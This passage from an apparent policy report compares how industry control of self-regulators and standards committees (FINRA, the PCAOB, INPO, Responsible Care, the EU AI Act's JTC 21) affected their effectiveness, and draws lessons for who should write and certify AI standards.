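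Whether this defence works depends on how many more companies join a scheme when it gives them seats. Suppose there are 100 equally harmful companies. A strict scheme would cut each member's harm by 40%, but only 20 companies would join. A scheme that gives companies half the seats would cut each member's harm by 10%, and 90 would join. The strict scheme would reduce total harm by 8% and the weaker one by 9%. If the weaker scheme attracted only 70 companies, it would reduce total harm by 7%, and the strict scheme would be better. I know of no good measurement of how many companies join because of the seats in any of these schemes.

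The sum also treats all companies alike. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and if the one that stays outside builds the most dangerous system, high membership among the others achieves little. MSI Integrity points to schemes that workers designed, with terms they can enforce in law, as evidence that companies will sometimes accept rules from a body they don't control. The defence also applies only to voluntary schemes. If a law required a certificate before release, developers would have to deal with the certifier whether or not they had seats on its board.

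### Commercial members and slow agreement

The most careful evidence on how quickly standards are set comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) linked a slowdown in its work between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would profit as the internet became commercial.

The task force has no fixed seats. Anyone can submit a draft, and a working group's chair decides whether the group has reached "rough consensus", which implies support from well over half of the active participants. In the manuscript version, Simcoe (2010) followed 2,601 drafts. He measured commercial participation by the share of .com and .net organisations on each group's mailing list in the year before a draft arrived. He called this share the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

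Commercial groups might have worked on harder problems, so Simcoe used a second kind of document, which the task force publishes without endorsing. These documents go through the same review, but companies have little reason to fight over them because nobody has to comply with them. He compared how much longer each kind took as commercial participation rose.

Standards took 774 days on average, and each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, so the typical standard took about eight months longer. Drafts from academic and non-profit authors took a further three to six months, which Simcoe attributed to these authors being less able or less willing to make concessions.

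Authors could have moved contested drafts to the unendorsed track, which would distort the comparison. Simcoe checked for this by using the wording of each draft's first version to estimate which track its authors had intended.

The delays came mainly from companies that wanted their own technology to win, so an industry majority does not guarantee quick agreement. The result for academic authors suggests that adding outsiders wouldn't necessarily speed up agreement either. Delay can also be useful because, in Simcoe's model, technology improves while the committee argues. The argument lasts too long only if members have a private stake in the outcome and can't cheaply compensate the losers.

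Companies need a common internet standard so that their products work together, and even those whose proposals are rejected usually want the dispute settled. An AI developer, however, may be content never to have a safety standard. Slow agreement would then harm the public more than the companies, especially if no government rule applied in the meantime.

### The American one-third limit

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American national standards, and its balance rule is meant to prevent control by one interest. Under the traditional criteria in ANSI (2021), no interest category may hold more than a third of the seats on the consensus body (the group whose vote approves the standard) if the standard is safety-related, or a majority if it is not. On a 12-seat committee, producers could therefore hold up to four seats for a safety-related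 standard and six for any other. Six producers voting together could block a standard, though they could not approve one alone.

The number of seats developers could take would therefore depend on whether an AI standard counts as safety-related. A standard for testing whether a model helps make weapons clearly concerns safety, but a company could argue that one on record-keeping or management does not.

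The categories matter as much as the limit. An ANSI notice for a standard on testing automatic ice makers lists three categories: producer, user and general. If a safety committee used only those three, each would need exactly a third of the seats, so a committee of ten could not comply. Adding categories makes the rule easier to satisfy, but it also makes it easier for developers and the auditors they pay to sit in separate categories.

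Organisations can also write the limit loosely into their own procedures. AARST (2026), an American association of radon specialists, states that no category "should" exceed one-third of a committee. Committee members serve as individuals, and anyone can ask for their affiliations, sponsors and categories. These details are useful because a member's affiliation may differ from their employer, and a sponsor may be paying for their time.

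There is little evidence that capping each interest's share of a committee leads to better standards. ANSI's reviewers can ask a standards writer to show how it tried to recruit a balanced committee, but balanced membership is not evidence of a good standard. Comparing safety standards with others would not show whether the cap helps, since the two deal with different products and risks. The findings on mixed boards suggest that a cap stops one interest from outvoting everyone else but does much less about problems of expertise, money or delay. American courts have also heard cases about companies that packed a standards vote with recruits, which a cap can prevent only if someone checks who is paying the members.

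## What happened when self-regulators gained or lost an industry majority?

The schemes compared so far differ in many ways besides who controls them, so it helps to follow one body as control of it changes. The best-known case is the regulator of American stockbrokers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, often under a government agency. Brokers ran it until the 1990s, when they lost their majority after a scandal over share prices. In November 2026 they asked for that majority back. Several proposals for private AI regulators copy the organisation's design.

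### Prices without odd eighths

The regulator was then the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which also owned the Nasdaq stock market. NASD's members included Nasdaq's market makers, dealers who offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one. Investors pay the difference, called the spread, to the dealers.

Nasdaq prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so competition between dealers should often have pushed the spread on popular shares down to 12.5 cents. William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994), in *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, studied 100 actively traded shares and found that dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth for 70 of them, including Apple. With only quarters in use, the spread could not fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes lost at least $250, instead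 of a possible $125.

Comparable shares on the New York and American exchanges traded at every eighth of a dollar. Christie and Schultz tested innocent explanations, such as trading volume and the ease of bargaining in round numbers, but none accounted for the pattern, which left open whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. In a second paper, Christie, Jeffrey Harris and Schultz showed that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths on 27 May, and spreads on those shares fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers followed the next trading day. Almost all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft switched together, which is hard to explain if each had been setting prices alone.

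The NASD asked a committee led by Warren Rudman, a former senator, to review how it was run. According to NASD's *Notice To Members 95-84* (1995), the committee rejected the claim that market makers controlled the association for their own benefit, but found that the NASD's structure had sometimes led to ineffective rules for Nasdaq and did not clearly separate regulating brokers from running a market. It recommended a parent board of nine, with five public members, three from industry and the chief executive. Brokers and the public would have had equal numbers on the nominating committees, but member firms would have kept their majority on the national committee that reviewed disciplinary cases.

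Eleven months later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the NASD, reached a much harsher conclusion. Over more than 18 months, its staff reviewed thousands of hours of taped conversations and hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, and took testimony from dozens of traders, officials and committee members, according to the appendix to the SEC report. The SEC found that the NASD had been aware of the pricing convention since 1990 and that market makers had too much influence over discipline. For example, the NASD emphasized pursuing people who used its automatic system for small orders. Day traders had learned to use that system to trade against dealers who were slow to update their prices.

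Rudman's committee, which the NASD chose, cleared the association of control by market makers, but a government agency with the power to compel evidence did not. The committee's review was not simply a whitewash, since its recommendations were stricter than its findings seemed to require. But anyone who relied on it would have believed that the association needed little more than modernising.

### The board that followed

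The NASD settled with the SEC on 8 August 1996 and accepted 14 undertakings, including one to give at least half the seats on its boards to people from outside the industry. It also agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement.

Under the by-laws in NASD's *Notice to Members 97-75* (1997), a 27-member board needed at least 14 non-industry governors, but only five or six governors had to be public. Others could come from companies whose shares traded on Nasdaq. The by-laws also defined industry narrowly. A lawyer counted as industry only if brokers supplied at least 20% of the lawyer's professional income or of the law firm's revenue, and an outside director of a brokerage firm did not count as industry.

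The same by-laws had a sensible way of enforcing the categories. The association's secretary collected information from each nominee and certified the nominee's category. If a governor's category changed in office and the board no longer met its quotas, the governor's term ended at once.

The gains for investors that researchers can measure most clearly came from newspaper coverage and a government rule, not from the new board. Dealers had resumed quoting in odd eighths in 1994, before the board changed. Spreads fell again in 1997, when the SEC began requiring dealers to display customers' orders that improved on their own quotes. Barclay, Christie and colleagues (1999) estimated that spreads on the affected shares dropped by about 30%. The board reform may have improved discipline, but it came with the extra money and a separate subsidiary for regulation, and nobody has isolated its effect.

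The NASD finished selling Nasdaq in 2006. In July 2007 it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated brokers to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA's first board had 11 public governors, 10 from industry and two chief executives. The SEC (2009) described this structure as balanced between public and industry, with seven seats set aside for firms of different sizes. Before the merger, each firm had one vote for the governors that members elected, so small firms could outvote large ones. Afterward, small firms could vote only for the three small-firm seats.

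Today's board has 23 seats, with 12 for public governors, 10 for industry and one for the chief executive, according to FINRA. The public majority is a single seat, so if one public governor is absent and the chief executive sides with industry, the vote can tie at 11 to 11. The chair is also from industry. Scott Curtis, chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James Financial, has been chair since 2025, and the board re-elected him in June (FINRA, 2026).

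### Answerable to whom?

Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority: Not Self-Regulation after All* (2015) that a body with a public majority is no longer self-regulatory, because its members cannot control it. But FINRA is private, so many of the laws that hold government agencies accountable, including those on rulemaking procedure and public records, do not apply to it. The Heritage Foundation (2017) made a similar case, calling FINRA "largely unaccountable to the industry or to the public". It also blamed FINRA's rules for much of the decline in the number of small brokers.

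Peirce's point is partly about who chooses the public governors. FINRA explains that its board appoints them from candidates proposed by its nominating committee, so neither investors nor the government chooses them. Still, "unaccountable" is an overstatement, because the SEC approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals from its disciplinary decisions and can remove its governors for misconduct. The gap in oversight is that the SEC usually reacts to what FINRA does and has little say in who runs it.

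The Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association, whose members are lawyers who represent investors, thinks FINRA's public governors are too close to the brokers. It wrote in its *FINRA Governance Review* that the industry had substantial control over FINRA even though the board then had 13 public governors and 10 from industry. FINRA's rule bars a public governor from having a material business relationship with a broker-dealer, but someone whose career and income come from fund management could satisfy the rule and still share the industry's outlook. FINRA's spokeswoman replied in Financial Advisor that every governor must be unbiased and vote for the good of investors, industry and the market, but that duty does not answer the complaint about who the governors are.

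Outsiders can't easily settle the matter by watching the board. InvestmentNews' *Finra's Board of Governors lacks transparency, critics say* (2018) reported that the board met in private and afterwards posted a video summary. A Heritage Foundation fellow wanted the meetings open to the public by default. A record of how each governor voted would show whether public governors ever defeat industry governors who vote together. Without one, both Peirce and the investors' lawyers base their arguments on the board's composition.

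FINRA's record with a public majority is mixed. In 2009 a committee of its board reported that staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 that the financier Allen Stanford was running a fraud. Staff doubted that his offshore certificates of deposit fell under their rules and set the warnings aside, so the public governors could not act on them.

Enforcement also became lighter without any change in the majority. FINRA filed 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, but actions against small firms rose by 27%, to 103, according to an analysis reported in The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System* (2026). Peltzman's model allows for a regulator that treats parts of one industry differently, and small brokers have long complained of such treatment. There are other possible explanations, such as large firms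 breaking fewer rules or settling more matters informally.

FINRA then commissioned an outside review, which made 24 recommendations. Most of those described in National Law Review's *FINRA Enforcement Review Calls for Major Reforms* would give firms more protection, such as time limits on bringing cases and a way to challenge burdensome demands for documents. Fairness to the accused is a legitimate aim, but the changes would also benefit the brokers.

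### The request to go back

FINRA filed its request for an industry majority with the SEC on 2 November 2026, and the SEC published notice of it on 10 November. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), the new board would have 13 to 20 members. Industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two, and the chief executive would keep a separate seat. The table shows the resulting seat split for boards of 13 and 20 members.

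| Board | Public | Industry | Chief executive | Industry's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudman committee's parent board (proposed 1995) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| FINRA now | 12 | 10 | 1 | 43% |
| FINRA's proposal, 20 members | 9 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| FINRA's proposal, 13 members | 5 | 7 | 1 | 54% |

Industry would have exactly half the votes on a board with an even number of members and a majority on a board with an odd number. With 20 members, the nine public governors and the chief executive could together tie a vote and stop a motion. With 13, industry could win every vote without the chief executive's support.

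Industry could also hold a majority on the executive, finance, nominating and regulatory policy committees. The nominating committee is probably the most important, because it proposes the public governors. Governors could serve nine consecutive years, up from six.

FINRA gives several reasons for the change. It expects a smaller board to be more efficient, and it wants firms of more sizes and business models to take part and the board to draw on more of the industry's expertise. It also says the conflict that led to the 1996 safeguards no longer exists, because it no longer owns Nasdaq. Bureaucracy Times lists the remaining protections as professional staff who decide on enforcement, adjudication without member involvement, internal auditing and SEC oversight. The audit committee would keep its public majority and a public chair.

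The separation from Nasdaq ended the conflict that worried Rudman's committee, since FINRA no longer writes rules for a stock market that it owns. But the SEC also found in 1996 that dealers had too much influence over discipline, and FINRA still disciplines dealers. The board appoints the chief executive, who oversees the staff deciding cases, and it approves their budget. An industry majority could therefore make enforcement milder without intervening in any case. Industry governors also don't need a majority to contribute expertise, since ten of them can already speak at every meeting.

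Bureaucracy Times reported on 23 November that the request was still pending. Besides approval of the rule change, FINRA needs release from the 1996 undertaking on board membership, for which it has applied separately. Under the securities laws, the SEC has 45 days from publication of a notice to approve the rule change, reject it or open proceedings, and it can extend that to 90. The SEC's first deadline falls in late December 2026.

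Some people in both camps would prefer a different overseer. A bill in Congress, the Restoring Accountability in Market Supervision Act, would transfer FINRA's powers to the SEC. Its sponsor, Representative Lisa McClain, spoke of FINRA's "industry-run private justice system" in The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*, although FINRA's board has a public majority. In the same article, the head of a financial technology company said that brokers and advisers would rather report to the SEC, which has fewer rules. Investors' lawyers, in a letter about arbitration (PIABA, 2025), urged FINRA to reject most of the changes that the securities industry's trade association wanted and said that their support for self-regulation depended on investor protection.

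### Auditing after Enron

American auditors lost far more than a majority. From the late 1970s the large accounting firms reviewed one another's work every three years, and a five-member Public Oversight Board, none of them practising auditors, oversaw the system. The board was independent by membership, but the profession paid for it, and it couldn't fine a firm or stop it from working. In 2000 the auditors' professional association refused to pay for special reviews the board had begun into whether firms were independent of their clients.

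None of the largest audit firms ever failed a peer review. In January 2002, a month after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte & Touche gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a passing review. The Public Oversight Board voted that month to dissolve itself.

Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (2005) that accounting firms gained clients after clean review reports and lost them after critical ones, so the reviews gave clients some useful information. The reviews seem to have been better at distinguishing between small firms than at testing large ones.

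The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints its five full-time members, and exactly two must be, or have been, certified accountants. If one of those two is the chair, that person must have been out of practice for at least five years. The board writes auditing standards, inspects firms, and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Its money comes mainly from fees that listed companies must pay by law, so auditors can't cut off its funding.

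Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the board could not inspect because governments, including China's, had refused to admit its inspectors. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a company might not survive and reported more weaknesses in financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had not differed before inspections began. Countries that refused inspectors may have changed in other ways over the same period, but this comparison is much better evidence than a list of board seats.

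Clients may also know less about their auditors under public control than they did under peer review, because the law keeps the new board's criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within a year. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found that the board's reports had no visible effect on which audit firms companies hired.

Keeping accountants in the minority on the board did not prevent capture by other routes either. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired staff from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case.

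The board's position has since weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have merged it into the SEC, but the provision was dropped in the Senate. The board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned that July at the request of the SEC's chairman. In January 2026 the SEC filled most of the seats with new members and made Demetrios Logothetis, a former partner at the accounting firm EY, the chair. Because the SEC appoints every member, a change of government can alter the board's direction faster than any change in the number of accountants on it.

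### Inspectors whom the nuclear industry controls

The nuclear power industry is the strongest case for self-regulation. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Utility executives ran its board, and every company that operated a commercial reactor joined.

Joseph Rees (1994) described how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked in *Hostages of Each Other*. Teams that included staff from other utilities spent about two weeks inspecting a plant, then graded it on a scale from 1 to 5. The report went to the company's chief executive and stayed confidential. Once a year INPO gathered the chief executives in one room, where they learned how their plants compared. Rees thought the embarrassment this caused was among INPO's most effective tools. The utilities' mutual insurer also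 took the ratings into account, so a poor grade could cost a utility money.

Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* that after Three Mile Island, utilities believed one more serious accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country. A careless company endangered all the others, so they had reason to pay for strict inspections and press poor performers to improve. Most utilities sold power in separate territories at the time, so they also had little to lose by sharing what they knew.

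Even so, INPO could not always make a member obey. It pressed Philadelphia Electric for years over its Peach Bottom plant, but little changed. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment. This time the criticism had an effect, and the company's two top executives left in early 1988.

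American reactors ran at under 60% of their capacity in 1980 and at about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the federal regulator also tightened its rules after 1979, and no similar group of reactors stayed outside INPO, so nobody can say how much. Rees relied heavily on interviews with people in the industry, who had reason to think well of their own institute. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity that acid had eaten into the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor government inspectors had noticed it.

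Confidentiality made the inspections more candid, but it kept the public from checking them. A campaign group sued to see INPO's reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keep them secret.

### Responsible Care without penalties

In response to a gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the main American chemical trade association required its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care. It began in 1988 and set out 106 management practices, covering everything from waste to transport. In its early years, companies assessed their own progress, and the association did not publish each company's results or punish those that fell behind.

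Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that factories must report to the government. They adjusted for each plant's size and sector, so that a factory making an inherently dirty product did not look worse for that reason alone. Members were not improving faster than the others, and there was some evidence that they were improving more slowly. The programme also attracted companies that polluted more than others in their sectors. These companies had the most to gain from a better reputation.

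Companies chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from non-members in ways King and Lenox could not see. In two later studies (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to remove this problem by isolating differences in membership that a plant's own performance could not have caused. The two outcomes they studied moved in opposite directions.

| Outcome, 1988–2001 | Estimated effect of joining Responsible Care |
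|---|---|
| Pollution, weighted by how toxic it is | 15.9% higher |
| Likelihood of an accident at a plant | 69.3% lower |

Their method depends on assumptions that nobody can fully test, and the accident figure is surprisingly large, but the direction of the effect makes sense. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its staff and brings publicity that hurts every chemical company. Routine emissions mostly harm neighbours, who may never find out. A programme without penalties seems to have helped companies do what was already in their interest. In the mid-2000s the association began to require outside certification of members' management systems. This partly answered King and Lenox's criticism, although a certified management system does not guarantee lower emissions.

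### Power, evidence and shared losses

The number of outsiders on the board predicts these results poorly.

| Body | Outsiders on the board | What a failing firm risked |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' peer review, 1977–2002 | All five members | A critical report, which the largest firms never received |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | At least three of five | Fines, or a ban on auditing listed companies |
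| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | None in its early decades | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, and attention from a regulator that could shut the plant |
| Responsible Care, 1988–2001 | None | Very little |

The all-outsider board over the auditors had the worst failure, and INPO, the all-industry nuclear institute, had probably the best record. The stronger bodies differed from the weaker ones chiefly in the penalty a firm faced, which could come from outside the body. INPO couldn't close a reactor, but the government could, and utilities preferred to hear about a fault from INPO first. An AI evaluator run by industry might work the same way if an agency behind it could delay a model's release. Without such an agency, it would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program.

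Effective oversight also depends on access to evidence. The NASD's critics prevailed because two economists could find the pattern in public prices without anyone's permission, and because dealers' telephone calls were taped. The law required factories to report their toxic emissions, and without those reports King and Lenox would have had only the industry's account. AI developers release few comparable records of how their models behave in testing. A public majority without such records would be in roughly the same position as the Public Oversight Board, which saw mostly what the firms showed one another.

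Control of the budget mattered in auditing, where the profession stopped paying for an inquiry it disliked. But utilities also paid for INPO, and brokers paid for the extra enforcement that the NASD carried out after 1996 under an SEC order. Industry money does the most damage when the payer can withhold it in response to a finding.

The reason nuclear utilities accepted strict inspections applies only partly to AI. Developers share some risks, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring heavy regulation on all of them. But unlike most utilities in the 1980s, they also compete for the same customers. A developer may gain business when a rival fails a test and lose business when it delays its own release to fix a fault. Its engineers, serving as inspectors, would see competitors' most valuable secrets. An industry-run institute for frontier AI would therefore need more government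 help than INPO had, even though the nuclear regulator could shut down a plant.

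## Who writes and certifies AI standards today?

The standards that AI certifiers use come mainly from committees in which countries vote and companies supply many of the people. The main international committee is SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001. Each participating country casts one vote through its national standards body. Under the general ISO and IEC rules, a draft becomes a standard if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. On a ballot with 30 votes, eight countries could block a standard.

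The voting rule does not restrict who speaks for a country. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 in January 2025. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of SC 42's working groups, and a working group's leader judges when the group has reached consensus. In the most recent breakdown of ISO participants the investigators could find, from 2004, industry and consultants made up half and non-governmental organisations 3%.

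### The committee behind the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data and keep the systems accurate, but it leaves the technical detail to "harmonised standards". The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write these. If the Commission approves a finished standard, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the matching requirement of the Act.

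CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. National standards bodies appoint experts, who draft the standards in five working groups and speak there for themselves and their employers. Anyone from a member country can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. The national bodies then vote, and larger countries' votes count for more. Each body settles its position beforehand in a "mirror committee" of its own members.

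A company can influence a standard in two ways, through its experts in the working groups and through the national mirror committees. While a small German firm can join the German committee, a multinational can join one in every country where it has an office. People involved told Corporate Europe Observatory that some companies also pay consultants to join committees in countries where they have no office. One expert watched people from seven countries make nearly the same point, then realised they all had the same manager.

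Some national bodies publish their committee membership lists. Industry held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society groups held 4% of the French places and two of the 89 British ones. The lists may understate the imbalance, because many members do little. An officer on one national committee said that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the text. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee agreed, so Microsoft does not control those countries' votes, but it does have a say in how they argue.

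### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish JTC 21's membership, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory instead searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others whom colleagues or conference pages described as members. It identified 143 people this way.

| Type of member | People | Share |
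|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together accounted for 55% of the members. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for American companies, including four each for Microsoft and IBM.

The list was incomplete, and the investigators could not confirm every membership. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the total at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, corporations and consultancies could have made up anywhere from 39% of members (if none of the missing 57 belonged to either) to 68% (if all of them did). Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports membership online. But the method may overcount industry somewhat, because consultants can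 win clients by advertising their membership, while civil servants have little to gain.

Officials at the European Commission accepted at the time that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. A year later, in February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The figure came from a questionnaire that one of the committee's own task groups launched in March 2025.

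Both counts could be accurate if some consultants called themselves independent. On Corporate Europe Observatory's list, 65 people worked for neither a corporation nor a consultancy. If all 65 fell into the questionnaire's four groups, counting seven of the 24 consultants as independent would give those groups 72 of the 143 places, a majority. The committee was also growing, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts its size at more than 300 experts. Members who care about diversity are also more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

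Outsiders can't settle the question because the results are on a platform that requires a login. Even the Commission has no independent way to check them. It told the Ombudsman that the only affiliation the platform lists for each expert is the national body that appointed them.

### Seats for consumers and workers

EU law requires the European standards bodies to encourage the representation of small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers. The EU funds one organisation to represent each of these interests. The grants in the table are yearly averages and pay for work on all standards, not just AI standards.

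| Organisation | Represents | EU grant | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

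None of the four has a vote. Small Business Standards, which receives the most money and leads the most important working group, is an industry body by the definition used here. It can be a useful check on large developers, because a rule that suits them may ruin a small firm, but small and large firms often want the same thing when it comes to the cost of safety tests. The consumer and union groups have less money for AI than the totals suggest, because they must also cover machinery, toys and everything else that European standards deal with.

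ANEC helped write the first AI standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Several public-interest experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts, but one non-profit participant needed nine months to get access to the documents. National governments offer little help in reaching the mirror committees, where the votes are decided. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) found that eight of the 14 member states that answered had no contact person to help small firms, campaign groups or academics take part.

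Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its expert groups, which would publish members' affiliations and minutes, require consultants to name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission refused. Members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the same rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

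That is a good reason to reject the conflict rule, but it doesn't apply to the other requests. Publishing the names of experts' employers excludes nobody, and the American limit for safety standards lets producers sit on a committee but caps their share at one-third. The Commission objected to disclosure on commercial grounds. It said that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, which includes selling standards, would need assessing, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the two bodies' commercial interests.

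In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She concluded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more open procedures and suggested how, but did not order any change.

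### How the first European standard diverged from ISO's

The best-documented dispute on JTC 21 was over whether Europe should adopt ISO/IEC 42001. CEN and CENELEC give priority to international standards, and more than a third of the standards on JTC 21's list closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for the matching European work. According to an expert who sat on both committees, American technology companies pushed hard to adopt the ISO standard unchanged.

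The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, mainly because of how it treats risk. ISO defines risk in relation to an organisation's own objectives, and the standard lets each company decide which risks to accept, whereas the AI Act is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have let a company weigh people's rights against its profit. JTC 21 eventually went through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing the rest.

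The resulting standard, EN 18286, sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers that follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It was the first harmonised standard for the Act, and others are still unfinished. The logging standard was a draft in July 2026, when Slovenia's standards body issued a version of it (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*, 2026).

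The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the quality management standard by more than a year, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay. Companies did benefit, since the EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the standards were late. For AI in products such as medical devices, the rules now apply from August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Still, nobody has shown that companies planned the delay. Small firms also needed the standards, and translating fundamental rights into technical requirements was new and difficult for everyone.

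Government officials probably influenced the outcome more than the stakeholder mix did. Seven were registered as observers on JTC 21 when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. They can't vote and don't draft, but in February 2025 the Commission reviewed every draft against a checklist and sent back its criticisms. The Commission can also refuse to publish a reference to a finished standard, which would remove most of the standard's value. Industry members knew this when they argued over the wording. Their position resembles that of the American nuclear utilities, whose own inspectors were backed by a regulator.

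### Who wrote the rules for frontier models

JTC 21's standards are for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers of general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, instead have a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025.

Independent chairs, mostly academics and including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the text. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. Developers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory considered this process even friendlier to industry than the standards committees, and its criticism of the private workshops is fair. But the companies had no vote on the text, and the chairs could leave a self-interested argument out of the next draft, whereas a company on a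 committee that works by consensus can hold out until the others give way.

A developer could also refuse to sign, as Meta did, so the chairs had to consider which rules companies would accept, even though none of the chairs represented a company.

### What certifiers must do to stay independent

Under the AI Act, a "notified body" is a certifier that a national government has designated to assess high-risk systems. The provider of a system may pay for its assessment, but Article 31 requires the body to be independent of that provider, of the provider's competitors, and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body's managers and assessors may not help design, develop, market or use high-risk AI systems, represent those who do, or sell consultancy that conflicts with their work as assessors.

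Article 31 also requires notified bodies to take part in European standards work, directly or through a representative, or at least to keep up with it. Certifiers therefore have a legal reason to join the committees that write the rules they will apply. Two of the people on Corporate Europe Observatory's list were from DEKRA, a German testing company. In March 2026 DEKRA announced that the Dutch accreditation body had accredited it to assess biometric systems. Biometric Update reported that by mid-October neither DEKRA nor BSI had announced its designation as a notified body.

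The EU AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves instead of using an outside certifier. The main exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, and even their providers may choose self-assessment if they have fully applied harmonised standards. That option will matter once standards cover the Act's technical requirements, which EN 18286 does not. JTC 21, the committee writing those standards, is therefore deciding both how strict the assessment is and whether an outsider has to run it. A biometrics company on the committee would like the standards to arrive soon and be easy to meet, while a certifier earns more if they are late.

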